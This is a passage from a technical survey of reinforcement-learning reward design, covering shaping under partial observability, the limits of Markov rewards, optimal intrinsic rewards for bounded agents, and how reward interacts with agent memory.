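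The cancellation also works when the potential depends on what the agent believes. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) assigned potentials to belief states, for example based on how certain the agent was. They tested this on RockSample, where an agent inspects rocks of unknown quality, earns 10 for sampling a good one, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead tended to take the certain 10 for leaving. A potential that favoured reducing uncertainty about the rocks before leaving raised its objective return considerably. This result is consistent with the pessimistic view, because the agent kept track of its beliefs and so already had the better plan available. The shaping only helped it find that plan despite its short planning horizon.

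### A ceiling for every reward

Shaping is deliberately cautious, so its failure to improve the best policy might only show that the designer should be bolder. Suppose, then, that the designer may replace the reward with anything at all, including a reward computed from states that the agent cannot see. The agent learns from this internal reward and ends up with some policy π̂. Whatever the reward was, π̂ is a policy that the agent can carry out, so it belongs to the agent's class Π, and

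J(π̂) ≤ max J(π) over π in Π

Neither the right-hand side nor the best return with full information depends on the internal reward, so the representation gap is the same for every internal reward. If the two-state task is equally likely to start in either state, a memoryless agent's return cannot exceed 0, or −9 if the agent must always repeat the same action. A better reward might raise the per-step return of Williams and Singh's agent from −0.64 to 0 sooner, but could never raise it above 0.

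Rewards can carry information that the agent's observations lack. Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed one of their potentials from the shortest path to the goal, using a map of the whole grid, so during training the reward depended on walls that the agent could not see. Such a reward can affect learning, as their experiments showed, and it changes the weights of the agent's network. But the trained policy still receives only the local view, and the agent cannot memorize one route because the grid changes with every episode. On a single fixed grid it might, since training could build the right reaction to each view into the weights, but the network could have represented that policy from the start.

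The inequality is close to a tautology, so it is hard to dispute but not very useful in practice. It does not indicate how far below the limit an agent will perform.

### When a reward cannot pick out the best policy

Reaching the ceiling may be difficult too, because the best policy in the class can be one that a given learner will not single out under any reward. In the two-state task with an even start, that policy is the coin-flip. Consider a Q-learner that treats its only observation as if it were the state, and so keeps just two entries, Q(A) and Q(B). Singh and colleagues worked out where Q-learning settles under aliasing when the agent explores with fixed probabilities. Each entry becomes an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often each of them lies behind the observation. With a single observation, this gives

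Q(A) = r̄(A) + γ max Q
Q(B) = r̄(B) + γ max Q

where r̄ is the average immediate reward of the action. The last terms are identical, so Q(A) − Q(B) = r̄(A) − r̄(B). The learner prefers whichever action pays more on average at once. It can end up with an even coin-flip only if the two averages are equal and it breaks ties at random. Even then, its table rates "always A" just as highly, although that policy has an objective return of −9.

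The tie depends on how the agent explores. If it chooses A with probability p, then r̄(A) is 1 − 2p and r̄(B) is 2p − 1, which are equal only at p = 1/2. At p = 0.6, the averages are −0.2 and 0.2, and the table entries settle at 1.6 for A and 2 for B. If the agent then stops exploring and follows its table, it will choose B forever, expecting a return of 2 and getting −8 or −10. Shaping with the potentials of 5 and 0 is even worse for this learner. It leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes the difference between the averages 6.5 − 4p, which is positive for every p, so the tie that the coin-flip depended on disappears and the agent always settles on A.

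Methods that search over action probabilities directly do better. The mean objective reward of −(1 − 2p)² has a single peak at p = 1/2, and Williams and Singh's algorithm climbed it. That peak exists because the reward depends on the hidden state. If the reward could depend only on the observation and the action, the mean would be p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B). This is a straight line in p, so the coin-flip could again at best tie with always choosing one action, and only if r(A) = r(B).

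Rewards can fail to single out a behaviour even when the agent sees everything. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For a set of acceptable policies, a reward succeeds if all of them are optimal from the starting state and every other deterministic policy is strictly worse. They proved that under each definition, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

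The smallest example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. A reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude it. Their summary gives a more familiar task, which is to go all the way around a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its position on the grid does not show.

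Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. In a finite environment, a reward function is a list of unknown numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy's return is a weighted sum of these numbers, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state, adjusted for discounting. Requiring an acceptable policy to beat an unacceptable one by at least ε therefore gives a linear inequality. The algorithm collects these inequalities, adds equations that make the acceptable policies equally good, and uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, the algorithm returns the reward. Otherwise, it reports that none exists.

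There may be very many unacceptable policies, but the algorithm needs to compare only those that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy that is not optimal can be made optimal through a series of improvements, each in one state. If the series starts with an unacceptable policy, the last policy before it reaches an acceptable one must be one of these neighbours. Because each step is an improvement, if every neighbour is worse than the acceptable policies, the policies earlier in the series are worse too.

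Abel and colleagues tested small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some sets fail because the reward must make all the acceptable policies tie exactly. If those policies need only be near-optimal and better than the rest, more sets have a suitable reward, but the two-state example still has none.

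*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces that failure to the designer's preference. The designer wants the second action after the first one in one case and the opposite in the other, so their ranking of two continuations reverses depending on what came before. This violates one of the paper's axioms for rational goals. The paper also notes that enlarging the state resolves the example. Someone who holds the pessimistic view can accept this reply, since enlarging the state changes what the agent can distinguish.

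The same paper has an example that comes very close to aliasing. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus a penalty proportional to the variance. If both first rewards are equally likely, always taking 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Taking the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. Once the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it knows the first reward when it chooses. If its state does not include that reward, no Markov reward can make the policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express risk-sensitive tasks and two other families of tasks.

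Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward made up of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Such a reward helps a designer specify the desired behaviour, but it does not lift the limit on an agent that cannot see or remember enough to carry that behaviour out.

In a shorter version of their paper, Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to detect when an agent's representation of the state may be insufficient for a task. But finding a reward does not show that the representation is sufficient, because the algorithm assumes that the agent sees the state. It would find a reward for the two-state task, where rewards of +1 and −1 already make the right actions optimal, but the memoryless agent still could not carry out those actions.

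### What the ceiling takes for granted

The bound compares rewards for a fixed policy class, so it does not cover a redesign that also gives the agent a new sensor or a larger network. The class includes every policy the agent could already carry out, even those it has not learned. If the agent has a memory bit that it never uses, as it might in Peshkin and colleagues' setup, a new reward could teach it to use the bit. Its return might then rise dramatically without exceeding the bound, because the class already included policies that use the bit.

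The proof also assumes that the policy does not receive the reward as an input. Suppose the agent in the two-state task can read its last reward. It could choose B at the start and after +1, and A after −1. It would then earn +1 on two of every three steps, an average of 1/3, which beats the memoryless limit. With the potentials of 5 and 0, the shaped reward also tells the agent which state it is in, because −1.5 and 5.5 occur only when it is now in 1a, and −4 and −1 only when it is now in 1b. The agent can therefore earn the full objective reward from the second step on. The shaping still doesn't change the agent's incentives, but the reward now acts as an extra observation. The agent would need to keep receiving this reward after training, from someone or something that can see the state.

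A reward that depends on history raises a similar issue if the agent can read the record used to compute the reward, because that record then serves as memory.

An agent that keeps learning can also use its table of learned values as memory. Suppose the agent in the two-state task receives an internal reward of −1 at every step, whatever it does. This reward gives no incentive to prefer any policy, since all policies earn the same. The agent is a Q-learner that always takes the action with the higher entry in its table, chooses A when the entries are equal, and updates the table after every step. Both entries start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, choosing A lowers A's entry to −0.5, so the agent chooses B next, which lowers B's entry to −0.5 as well. The entries are equal again, so the agent returns to A. In exact arithmetic it alternates forever, because the entries approach −10 without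 reaching it. With an even start its objective return is 9, the same as for an agent with one bit of memory, because the table records which action it took last. If the designer froze the table at any point, the agent would then repeat a single action and earn −1 at every step after the first.

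## The view that limited agents need a different reward

The Q-learner just described earns a long-run average objective reward of 1 per step when it is trained with a constant reward of −1. It earns less when it is trained with the objective reward itself. The same updates then lead it to earn +1 on one step in three if it starts in 1a, for an average of −1/3 per step, and on one step in two if it starts in 1b, for an average of 0. A designer who has to use this learner and cares only about objective return should give it the constant reward.

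On the second view of reward design, such cases are common. Practical agents nearly always have some limit, so the reward that produces the best behaviour will often differ from the one the designer uses to judge it.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the internal reward as one more setting of the agent, like its learning rate. The designer has a set of candidate rewards and picks the one that leads this particular agent to the highest objective return:

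R* = arg max over candidates R of E[U(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent uses R in its environment, and U(h) is the objective return of that history. The agent's sensors, memory and learning rule all affect h, so the best reward depends on them as well as on the task. The definition guarantees only that R* does at least as well as the objective reward if the objective reward is among the candidates.

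The idea came from thinking about animals, with evolution as the designer and reproductive fitness as the objective. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. People are bad at telling species of snake apart, and a mistake can be fatal, so fearing all snakes may serve them better than fearing only the dangerous ones.

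An experiment by Sorg shows how far the best internal reward for an agent can differ from the designer's reward. A Q-learner moves around a six-by-six grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can get a fish only by carrying a worm to it uneaten. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and, for each lifetime, used a search to find the best internal rewards for eating a fish, eating a worm and eating nothing.

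The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward gave a high reward for worms and a large penalty for fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. Eating worms from the start earns roughly 0.04 × 26,000 = 1,040 by step 26,000, so an agent that starts fishing at step 12,000 has to earn about 0.074 per step to catch up by then, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and punished eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait before it could fish. Even when Sorg added the most helpful constant to the objective reward, the agent did not switch to fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

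Potential-based shaping could not have reversed the ranking like this, since it preserves the designer's preferences. Singh, Lewis and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of shaping, because preserving the optimal policy is of little use to an agent that will never reach it. In the fishing task, though, the agent sees the whole state and could learn to fish given enough time. The new reward therefore reduced its learning gap, which the pessimistic view accepts is possible.

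### Six types of agent

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) defines six types of agent to separate the effect of changing the reward from the effect of tuning everything else. In the paper, θ stands for all the agent's settings except its reward, such as planning depth, learning rate and state representation. Each type is the solution to a different optimisation problem, but objective return is always the measure of success.

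| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings with no limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective reward | A: conventional | B: θ-optimal | C: θ-unbounded |
| Best internal reward | D: F-optimal | E: boundedly optimal | F: unbounded |

The F in "F-optimal" stands for the return function. Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so performance can only stay the same or improve. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. These orderings don't rank B against D, so tuning the settings may improve performance more or less than changing the reward.

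The loss due to the agent's limits is the gap between B and C. An internal reward "mitigates boundedness" if it recovers some of that loss, so that B < E ≤ C. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this happens for many environments and many kinds of limit, and that an agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward. The 2010 paper states the second conjecture as equal performance for E and F, but its reasoning applies to C and F, and Sorg's thesis makes the claim for that pair. C already has the best possible mapping from histories to actions, so a new reward cannot improve it. Reward design can therefore help less as the available agents approach C.

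C too must rely on observations, so it lacks full information. In the two-state task with an even start, C earns 9 and an agent that sees the state earns 10. The ceiling from the previous section also applies to E. The two views are compatible so far, because one puts a limit on E and the other holds that B is often well below that limit.

### Planning depth in the corridor world

The first experiment by Sorg and colleagues varies a single limit, how many steps ahead the agent plans. The agent is a bird that moves around a three-by-three grid made up of three corridors, joined at one end and closed at the other. A worm lies at one of the closed ends. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at random at one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms per step as possible. The bird sees its own location, the worm's location and whether it has just eaten, so there is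 no aliasing.

The agent estimates the probability of each transition by counting, and then looks d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, ·)], with Q₀ = 0

The sum is over next states s′, T is the estimated transition probability, and γ is 0.99. The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. Going from the end of one outer corridor to the end of the other takes six moves, and eating takes a seventh action. The reward arrives one step later, when the bird is full, so the agent needs a search depth of 8 to foresee every meal. A perfect agent would eat a worm every 6⅓ steps on average, or about 0.158 worms per step. With a shallower search, the agent often finds no worm within reach, so no action appears to have any value and it moves at random.

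The candidate rewards combined two features. One was 1 if the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. This feature is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. Giving it a positive weight makes the agent search the corridors systematically instead of wandering. At each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights using runs of 10,000 steps. They then compared the best reward they found with the objective reward over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials.

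At depth 0 the two rewards did equally well, because an agent that does not look ahead acts at random whatever its reward. They were also equal at depths of 8 and above, where the objective reward already led to the best behaviour. The new reward helped greatly between these depths, especially at middling ones, and in some cases it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits, with a new reward bringing little benefit to agents that are nearly perfect or too weak to use it.

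Shaping could have helped here too, although it never changes the best long-run policy. Over a plan of d steps, the shaping rewards leave a final term, γᵈΦ(s_d), as they do when an episode stops. This term serves as an estimate of the value of the position where the search ends, which is how potentials helped the short-sighted planner of Eck and colleagues. With V* as the potential and an accurate model, the planner would need to look only one step ahead to choose the best action.

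So from depth 1 upwards, the best policy was available to the agent, and the whole shortfall was a learning gap. The recency feature still has the practical advantage that the designer does not need to know V*. Sorg also shows that for some agents and environments, the best potential-based shaping reward is worse than the best reward of any kind.

Sorg and colleagues also found gains in a version where the bird cannot see the worm and in two where its model is wrong, one with a dark room and one with a strong wind. The internal rewards in those tests depended on the agent's history, so they may have served as memory.

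### Acrobot at different resolutions

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on Acrobot, a standard problem that they had not designed themselves. Acrobot is a simulated arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at the joint between the links. The agent has to swing the tip above a line one link's length higher than the fixed joint. It sees both angles and both speeds, but these vary continuously, so it can store only approximate values.

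The agent was a Q-learner that stored its values in 48 overlapping grids, with each dimension divided into k bins. Increasing k lets the agent distinguish more situations but slows learning, because it generalises less from each experience. The objective was to complete 50 episodes in as few steps as possible, so the objective reward was −1 per step. The candidate rewards added a multiple of the tip's height h, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.5 at the goal line.

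The best internal reward was roughly h − 0.1 at every resolution. It helped at all of them except the coarsest, k = 2, where the stored values were too crude for the agent to use the height. At many resolutions, improving the reward helped more than increasing the resolution.

This reward would fail the tests for safe shaping. An agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn a positive reward at every step, so it would have a reason never to finish, like Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle. The Q-learner evidently did not learn to do this in its 50 episodes. A reward that suits one limited agent may therefore harm a more capable one.

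Neither experiment fully tests the conjecture that E beats B. Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so Sorg and colleagues compared A with D, keeping the settings fixed and changing only the reward. Better settings alone might have produced some of the gain. Sorg replies that a single fixed setting is also a limited set of settings, so the comparison is enough to prove the point in principle. The comparison is weaker evidence for a designer who can tune both the settings and the reward.

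Sorg also proves that a reward bonus can make up for one kind of limit. Suppose an agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in but lacks the computation to plan over how those probabilities will change. It plans instead as if it were in the average environment, which makes it explore badly. With a bonus based on the variance of its beliefs, the agent will, with high probability, act nearly optimally on all but a bounded number of steps.

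### Searching by simulation

The simplest way to solve the optimal reward problem is to try each candidate reward. In an inner loop, the agent learns or plans to maximise one candidate. An outer loop compares the objective returns from these runs and keeps the candidate with the highest objective return.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues compared 54,000 rewards in a world with two boxes. Food appears only in closed boxes. When the agent opens one, it has to eat on the next step or the food escapes, and an open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition the agent lived for 20,000 steps, with no food during the first 10,000. The best reward gave the agent 0.5 for eating when both boxes were open and 0.3 when only one was. A hungry agent got −0.01 on the step when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference made the agent practise opening boxes before there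 was any food, so it was ready when food appeared. The best reward based on eating alone gave it no reason to practise.

This comparison comes closer to B against E, because Singh, Lewis and colleagues tried several learning rates and exploration rates with each reward and kept the best result. The agent also saw everything relevant to its task, including the state of both boxes from anywhere in the grid, and its main limit was the length of its life.

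Searching this way takes at least one complete agent lifetime per candidate reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls the resulting gains "weak mitigation" because they don't account for the resources the search uses.

### Following a gradient

Sorg's thesis develops a method for improving the reward during a single lifetime of an agent that plans with a model. Planning is a fixed procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, so the reward's coefficients are indirectly parameters of the policy. The designer can therefore ask how a small change in each coefficient would affect objective return.

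The answer comes from two calculations. One is how the planned values respond to the coefficients β, and it has the same form as planning itself:

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)

Here o is the current observation, b* is the best next action according to the plan, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to β. The agent can compute this rate of change alongside its ordinary plan. It then chooses actions by a softmax rule, so a small change in values produces a small change in action probabilities. For the other calculation, standard policy-gradient methods estimate from experience how objective return responds to those probabilities.

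In the inner loop, the agent plans to maximise its current internal reward. The outer loop changes β, the only part of the agent that learns, in the direction that raises objective return. When the agent plans only one step ahead, it doesn't use its model, and the method becomes an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm whose "reward" is a table of preferences for actions. When the agent plans further ahead but still imperfectly, the reward is partly a goal and partly a correction for the planner's mistakes. In Sorg's experiments, agents that improved their reward this way did better than agents that used the objective reward directly.

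### Learning the reward alongside the policy

Many agents learn a policy without planning. For these, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, train a second neural network to produce an intrinsic reward. The inner loop changes the policy's parameters to raise the sum of objective and intrinsic reward. The outer loop changes the intrinsic reward's parameters to raise objective reward alone. With θ for the policy's parameters and η for those of the intrinsic reward, the two updates are:

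θ′ = θ + α · ∇_θ J(objective + intrinsic)

η′ = η + β · ∇_θ′ J(objective) · ∇_η θ′

The last factor measures how the policy update would change if the intrinsic reward changed slightly. The outer loop therefore accounts for the intrinsic reward's effect on only one policy update.

The two-state task is small enough to follow both updates by hand. A memoryless agent chooses A with probability p, so its objective reward averages −(1 − 2p)² per step, with slope 4(1 − 2p). Suppose it also gets an intrinsic reward of x, initially 0, whenever it chooses A. With step sizes of α = 0.05 and β = 10, each round has two updates:

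p ← p + 0.05 · [4(1 − 2p) + x]

x ← x + 2(1 − 2p)

Starting from p = 0.1, where the average is −0.64, p rises to 0.26, 0.40 and 0.51 over three rounds, and the average rises to almost exactly 0. Without the learned intrinsic reward, p would reach only 0.41 and the average −0.03. But on the next round the intrinsic reward pushes p past the target to 0.57, so p takes longer to settle than it would without that reward.

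Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent scored higher with the method than without it on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. A constant bonus for staying alive did better on only two games. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several settings of the new method on each game and reported the best, while the original agent kept its default settings.

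The tests on simulated robots did not involve this kind of tuning for each task. The robots received their objective reward only once every 20 steps. The learned intrinsic reward improved performance on four of the five tasks and reduced it on the fifth. Zheng and colleagues also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. On three of the five tasks, these policies did about as well as those trained on both rewards, so the second network had learned much of what the robot needed to do.

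### Looking ahead to the end of training

A reward that helps over one update may be bad in the long run. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) therefore runs the inner loop until the policy stops changing. The inner loop maximises a learned blend of the objective reward and a hint from the designer, such as a bonus for speed. The outer loop adjusts the blend to raise the resulting policy's objective return. It also favours blends that work with a low discount factor, since these have to give the agent feedback soon after it acts.

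Storing every step of training in order to trace its effects would take too much memory. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that the average policy update is zero once training has converged. If the reward changes slightly, the policy has to move just enough to make the update zero again, which gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A

where φ stands for the parameters of the blend, A measures how the update responds to the reward, and H how it responds to the policy. Computing this approximately takes time and memory in proportion to the number of parameters.

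The table shows average scores on two control tasks, where the best possible results are 500 for CartPole and about 1 for Mountain Car.

| Task and hint | Learned blend | Hint simply added | Hint used as a potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, hint follows a good policy | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, hint follows a bad policy | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, hint follows a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
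| Mountain Car, hint favours high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0 |

The learned blend was always close to the best result, while simply adding the hint failed badly when the hint was wrong. The last column is less fair to shaping than it looks, because most of these hints depend on the action and the shaping theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. With an action-dependent potential, shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which penalises the actions that the hint favours. This would explain why the good hint led to a score of 9 on CartPole and the bad one to a perfect 500.

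Gupta and colleagues also prove that a suitable reward can correct faults in the learning algorithm. Common policy-gradient methods leave out a discount term, which biases their updates. If the blend is flexible enough, some choice of reward and discount factor makes the biased method produce the same updates as the correct one. Ordinary shaping cannot do this because it leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. It may also make individual updates noisier.

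### Recent two-loop methods

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same structure to larger agents. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use one language model to write rewards for another. The inner loop trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a proposed reward. The outer loop trains a smaller model to write rewards that lead to more successes on a separate set of tasks. The outer loop treats each complete inner training run as a single trial and does not compute gradients through it.

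For household tasks in a text-based simulation, the proposer combined four scores, one for success and three for the quality of the early, middle and late steps. On types of task that the agent had not trained on, the success rate was 30% when only success was rewarded, 56% with the best hand-designed method, 65% with the proposer's reward, and 76% with a version that chose a new reward for each stage of training. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Models trained only on problems from the MATH benchmark got 59.1% right when rewarded for correct answers alone, 54.9% when the reward was a plain average of four scores that included formatting, and 60.5% with the proposer's reward.

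The success of the staged version suggests that the best reward can change as the agent learns. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presents similar methods based on teaching, in which an expert adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. *InterReal* (2026) automates such adjustments for simulated bodies that learn to handle objects. Its inner loop trains the movement policy, and its outer loop trains a second policy that sets the reward and is rewarded when tracking errors fall. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes work by Veeriah and colleagues in which the inner loop trains a set of skills and a policy for choosing between them, while the outer loop learns the reward for each skill and when the skill should end.

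Some of the theory of two-loop methods is about agents that can follow an optimal policy. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates the outer objective at the policy that is optimal for the inner one, and simplifies the gradient with a formula for that policy. The formula applies if the agent's policy class contains the optimal policy. A memoryless agent does not meet this condition when its best action depends on something it cannot see.

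## The view that reward helps only together with memory

The third view of reward design is that reward and memory are complements. A reward may get an agent to look for the information it needs, or train it to retain what it finds, but the information is no use unless the agent has a memory that can keep it until the agent has to act.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) analyses a small task that shows this. The agent must pick one of two objects at a junction, and only the right pick earns a reward of 1. It can go straight to the junction, or it can first visit a side room that shows which object is right. The junction looks the same either way. Here are the expected returns with γ = 0.9.

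| Agent | Goes straight to the junction | Visits the side room first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memoryless | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Remembers what it saw | 0.45 | 0.81 |

An agent that goes straight to the junction picks on its second step and is right half the time, so its return is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. Visiting the side room first delays the pick by one step, which lowers the value of a right pick to 0.81. The detour improves the agent's return only if it remembers what it saw there. With a bonus of 0.05 for entering the side room, the memoryless agent gets more internal reward by looking (0.455 against 0.45), so it looks, and its objective return drops to 0.405. Looking was already best for the agent with memory, and the bonus may help it discover this sooner.

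In terms of the two gaps, memory raises the limit from 0.45 to 0.81, and a reward can then help the agent reach it. This is consistent with the ceiling in the pessimistic view. The third view adds the testable prediction that the same change of reward should help agents with suitable memory much more than agents without it.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton whose state tracks the part of history on which the reward depends. Simple events, such as reaching a certain place, determine its next state and the reward. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee for an office. The machine starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 when the agent reaches the coffee. Arriving at the office earns a reward only in state 1. An agent that sees only its position cannot tell whether to head for the coffee or the office, but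 it can if it also sees the machine's state.

A reward machine can describe the reward exactly without giving the agent any useful memory. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a task in which three rooms open onto a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green room or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with one state can reproduce this reward, but it records nothing about where the cookie might be. A machine with three states can support the best policy, which is to press the button, check the blue room and then try the green one. With a fourth state, the machine can distinguish everything that matters for prediction: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

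Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine "perfect" if its state, together with the current observation, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

P(o′, r | history, a) = P(o′, r | o, u, a)

Here o is the current observation, u the machine's state, a the action, o′ the next observation and r the reward. The current machine state u and the events of the step just taken determine the next machine state u′. So the probabilities for the next pair (o′, u′) depend only on the current pair (o, u) and the action, as the definition of an MDP requires. An optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to exist, as is usual for an MDP, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this policy is also optimal for the original POMDP.

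They also prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, because the machine can have one state for each. In the two-state task with an even start, the three reachable belief states are an even belief, certainty about 1a and certainty about 1b. The machine records whether the agent's last action was A or B, or that it has not acted yet. A memoryless policy with access to this record earns 9, the same as the agent with one bit of memory.

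For some problems, no finite machine is enough. Malegaonkar and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin that an agent can glimpse as often as it likes before guessing heads or tails. If each glimpse is right 80% of the time, each glimpse of heads multiplies the odds of heads by four, so the number of possible beliefs has no limit. They prove that a machine needs at least H − 1 states to match the expected return of every policy over H steps.

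The definition of a perfect reward machine puts no condition on its rewards. To find one, Toro Icarte and colleagues search for the machine that best narrows down which events can come next, then fill in its rewards from averages. All the memory is in the machine's states, which the agent has to be able to read. Agents that learned a machine in this way did significantly better on three partially observable tasks than standard deep-learning agents with recurrent networks, but the designer had to supply detectors for the relevant events.

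Hyde and Santos use the rewards instead of those detectors to find out what is missing. If the same move from the same position sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, something in the history must explain the difference, so their method looks for the smallest machine that removes all such conflicts. This works for the coffee task, because arriving at the office earns a reward only some of the time. The method would find no conflict in the cookie task, where eating a cookie always earns a reward of 1, although the agent needs memory there too.

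### One bonus, six architectures

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested the third view's prediction by training six kinds of agent on three tasks, with and without exploration bonuses, ten times per combination. Five of the agents had a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Two of them used older designs, the GRU and the LSTM, which control what they keep with learned gates, and the other three used newer designs, RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2. The sixth agent had no memory.

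The experiments used two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B gives a larger bonus for observations that are less like those from earlier in the episode, which on a grid is close to counting visits to each position. NovelD gives a bonus only the first time the agent sees something in an episode, and only if it is sufficiently less familiar than what came just before. Neither bonus is potential-based, so either could change the best policy. The bonuses don't use the agent's hidden state, so every architecture was trained under the same bonus rule.

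In the hidden-path task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent can find its way by trial and error if it remembers which steps were safe. In the cue task, it has to see an object near its starting point, go down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. It sees only a three-by-three area of cells, so it has to search for the first object. In the recall task, it sees ten symbols one at a time, and its actions don't affect which symbols it sees. It must then reproduce them in reverse order, and the first mistake ends the episode.

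The table gives the success rate late in training, first without a bonus and then with E3B. The only task reward was for success.

| Architecture | Hidden path | Cue | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
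| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Memoryless | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Without a bonus, the agents with memory performed almost equally badly on the hidden path. Adding one improved GatedDeltaNet by 0.46 and RetNet by 0.40, but the GRU and the LSTM gained almost nothing. A poorly chosen bonus size probably doesn't explain this. In a separate test that varied the size tenfold, RetNet's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.48 as the bonus grew, while the GRU's didn't rise at all. The memoryless agent rarely succeeded without the bonus and almost never with it. The bonus drew it towards new cells, but it couldn't use what it found there, so it lost the few successes it used to get by wandering.

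On the cue task, the bonus brought the weaker agents up to the level of the others. The GRU, the LSTM and RetNet were at chance in all ten runs without it, but reached a success rate of at least 0.68 in every run with it. Remembering one of two objects takes a single bit, which all of these networks can store. Mamba-2 learned faster with the bonus, typically reaching a success rate of 0.75 after 1.3 million steps instead of 5.3 million. Its final success rate was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The memoryless agent did no better than guessing (0.50) even with the bonus. Its average without the bonus was 0.35 because three runs never succeeded.

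In the recall task, neither bonus changed any success rate by more than 0.08. The symbols in this task arrive on a fixed schedule, so exploring does not help.

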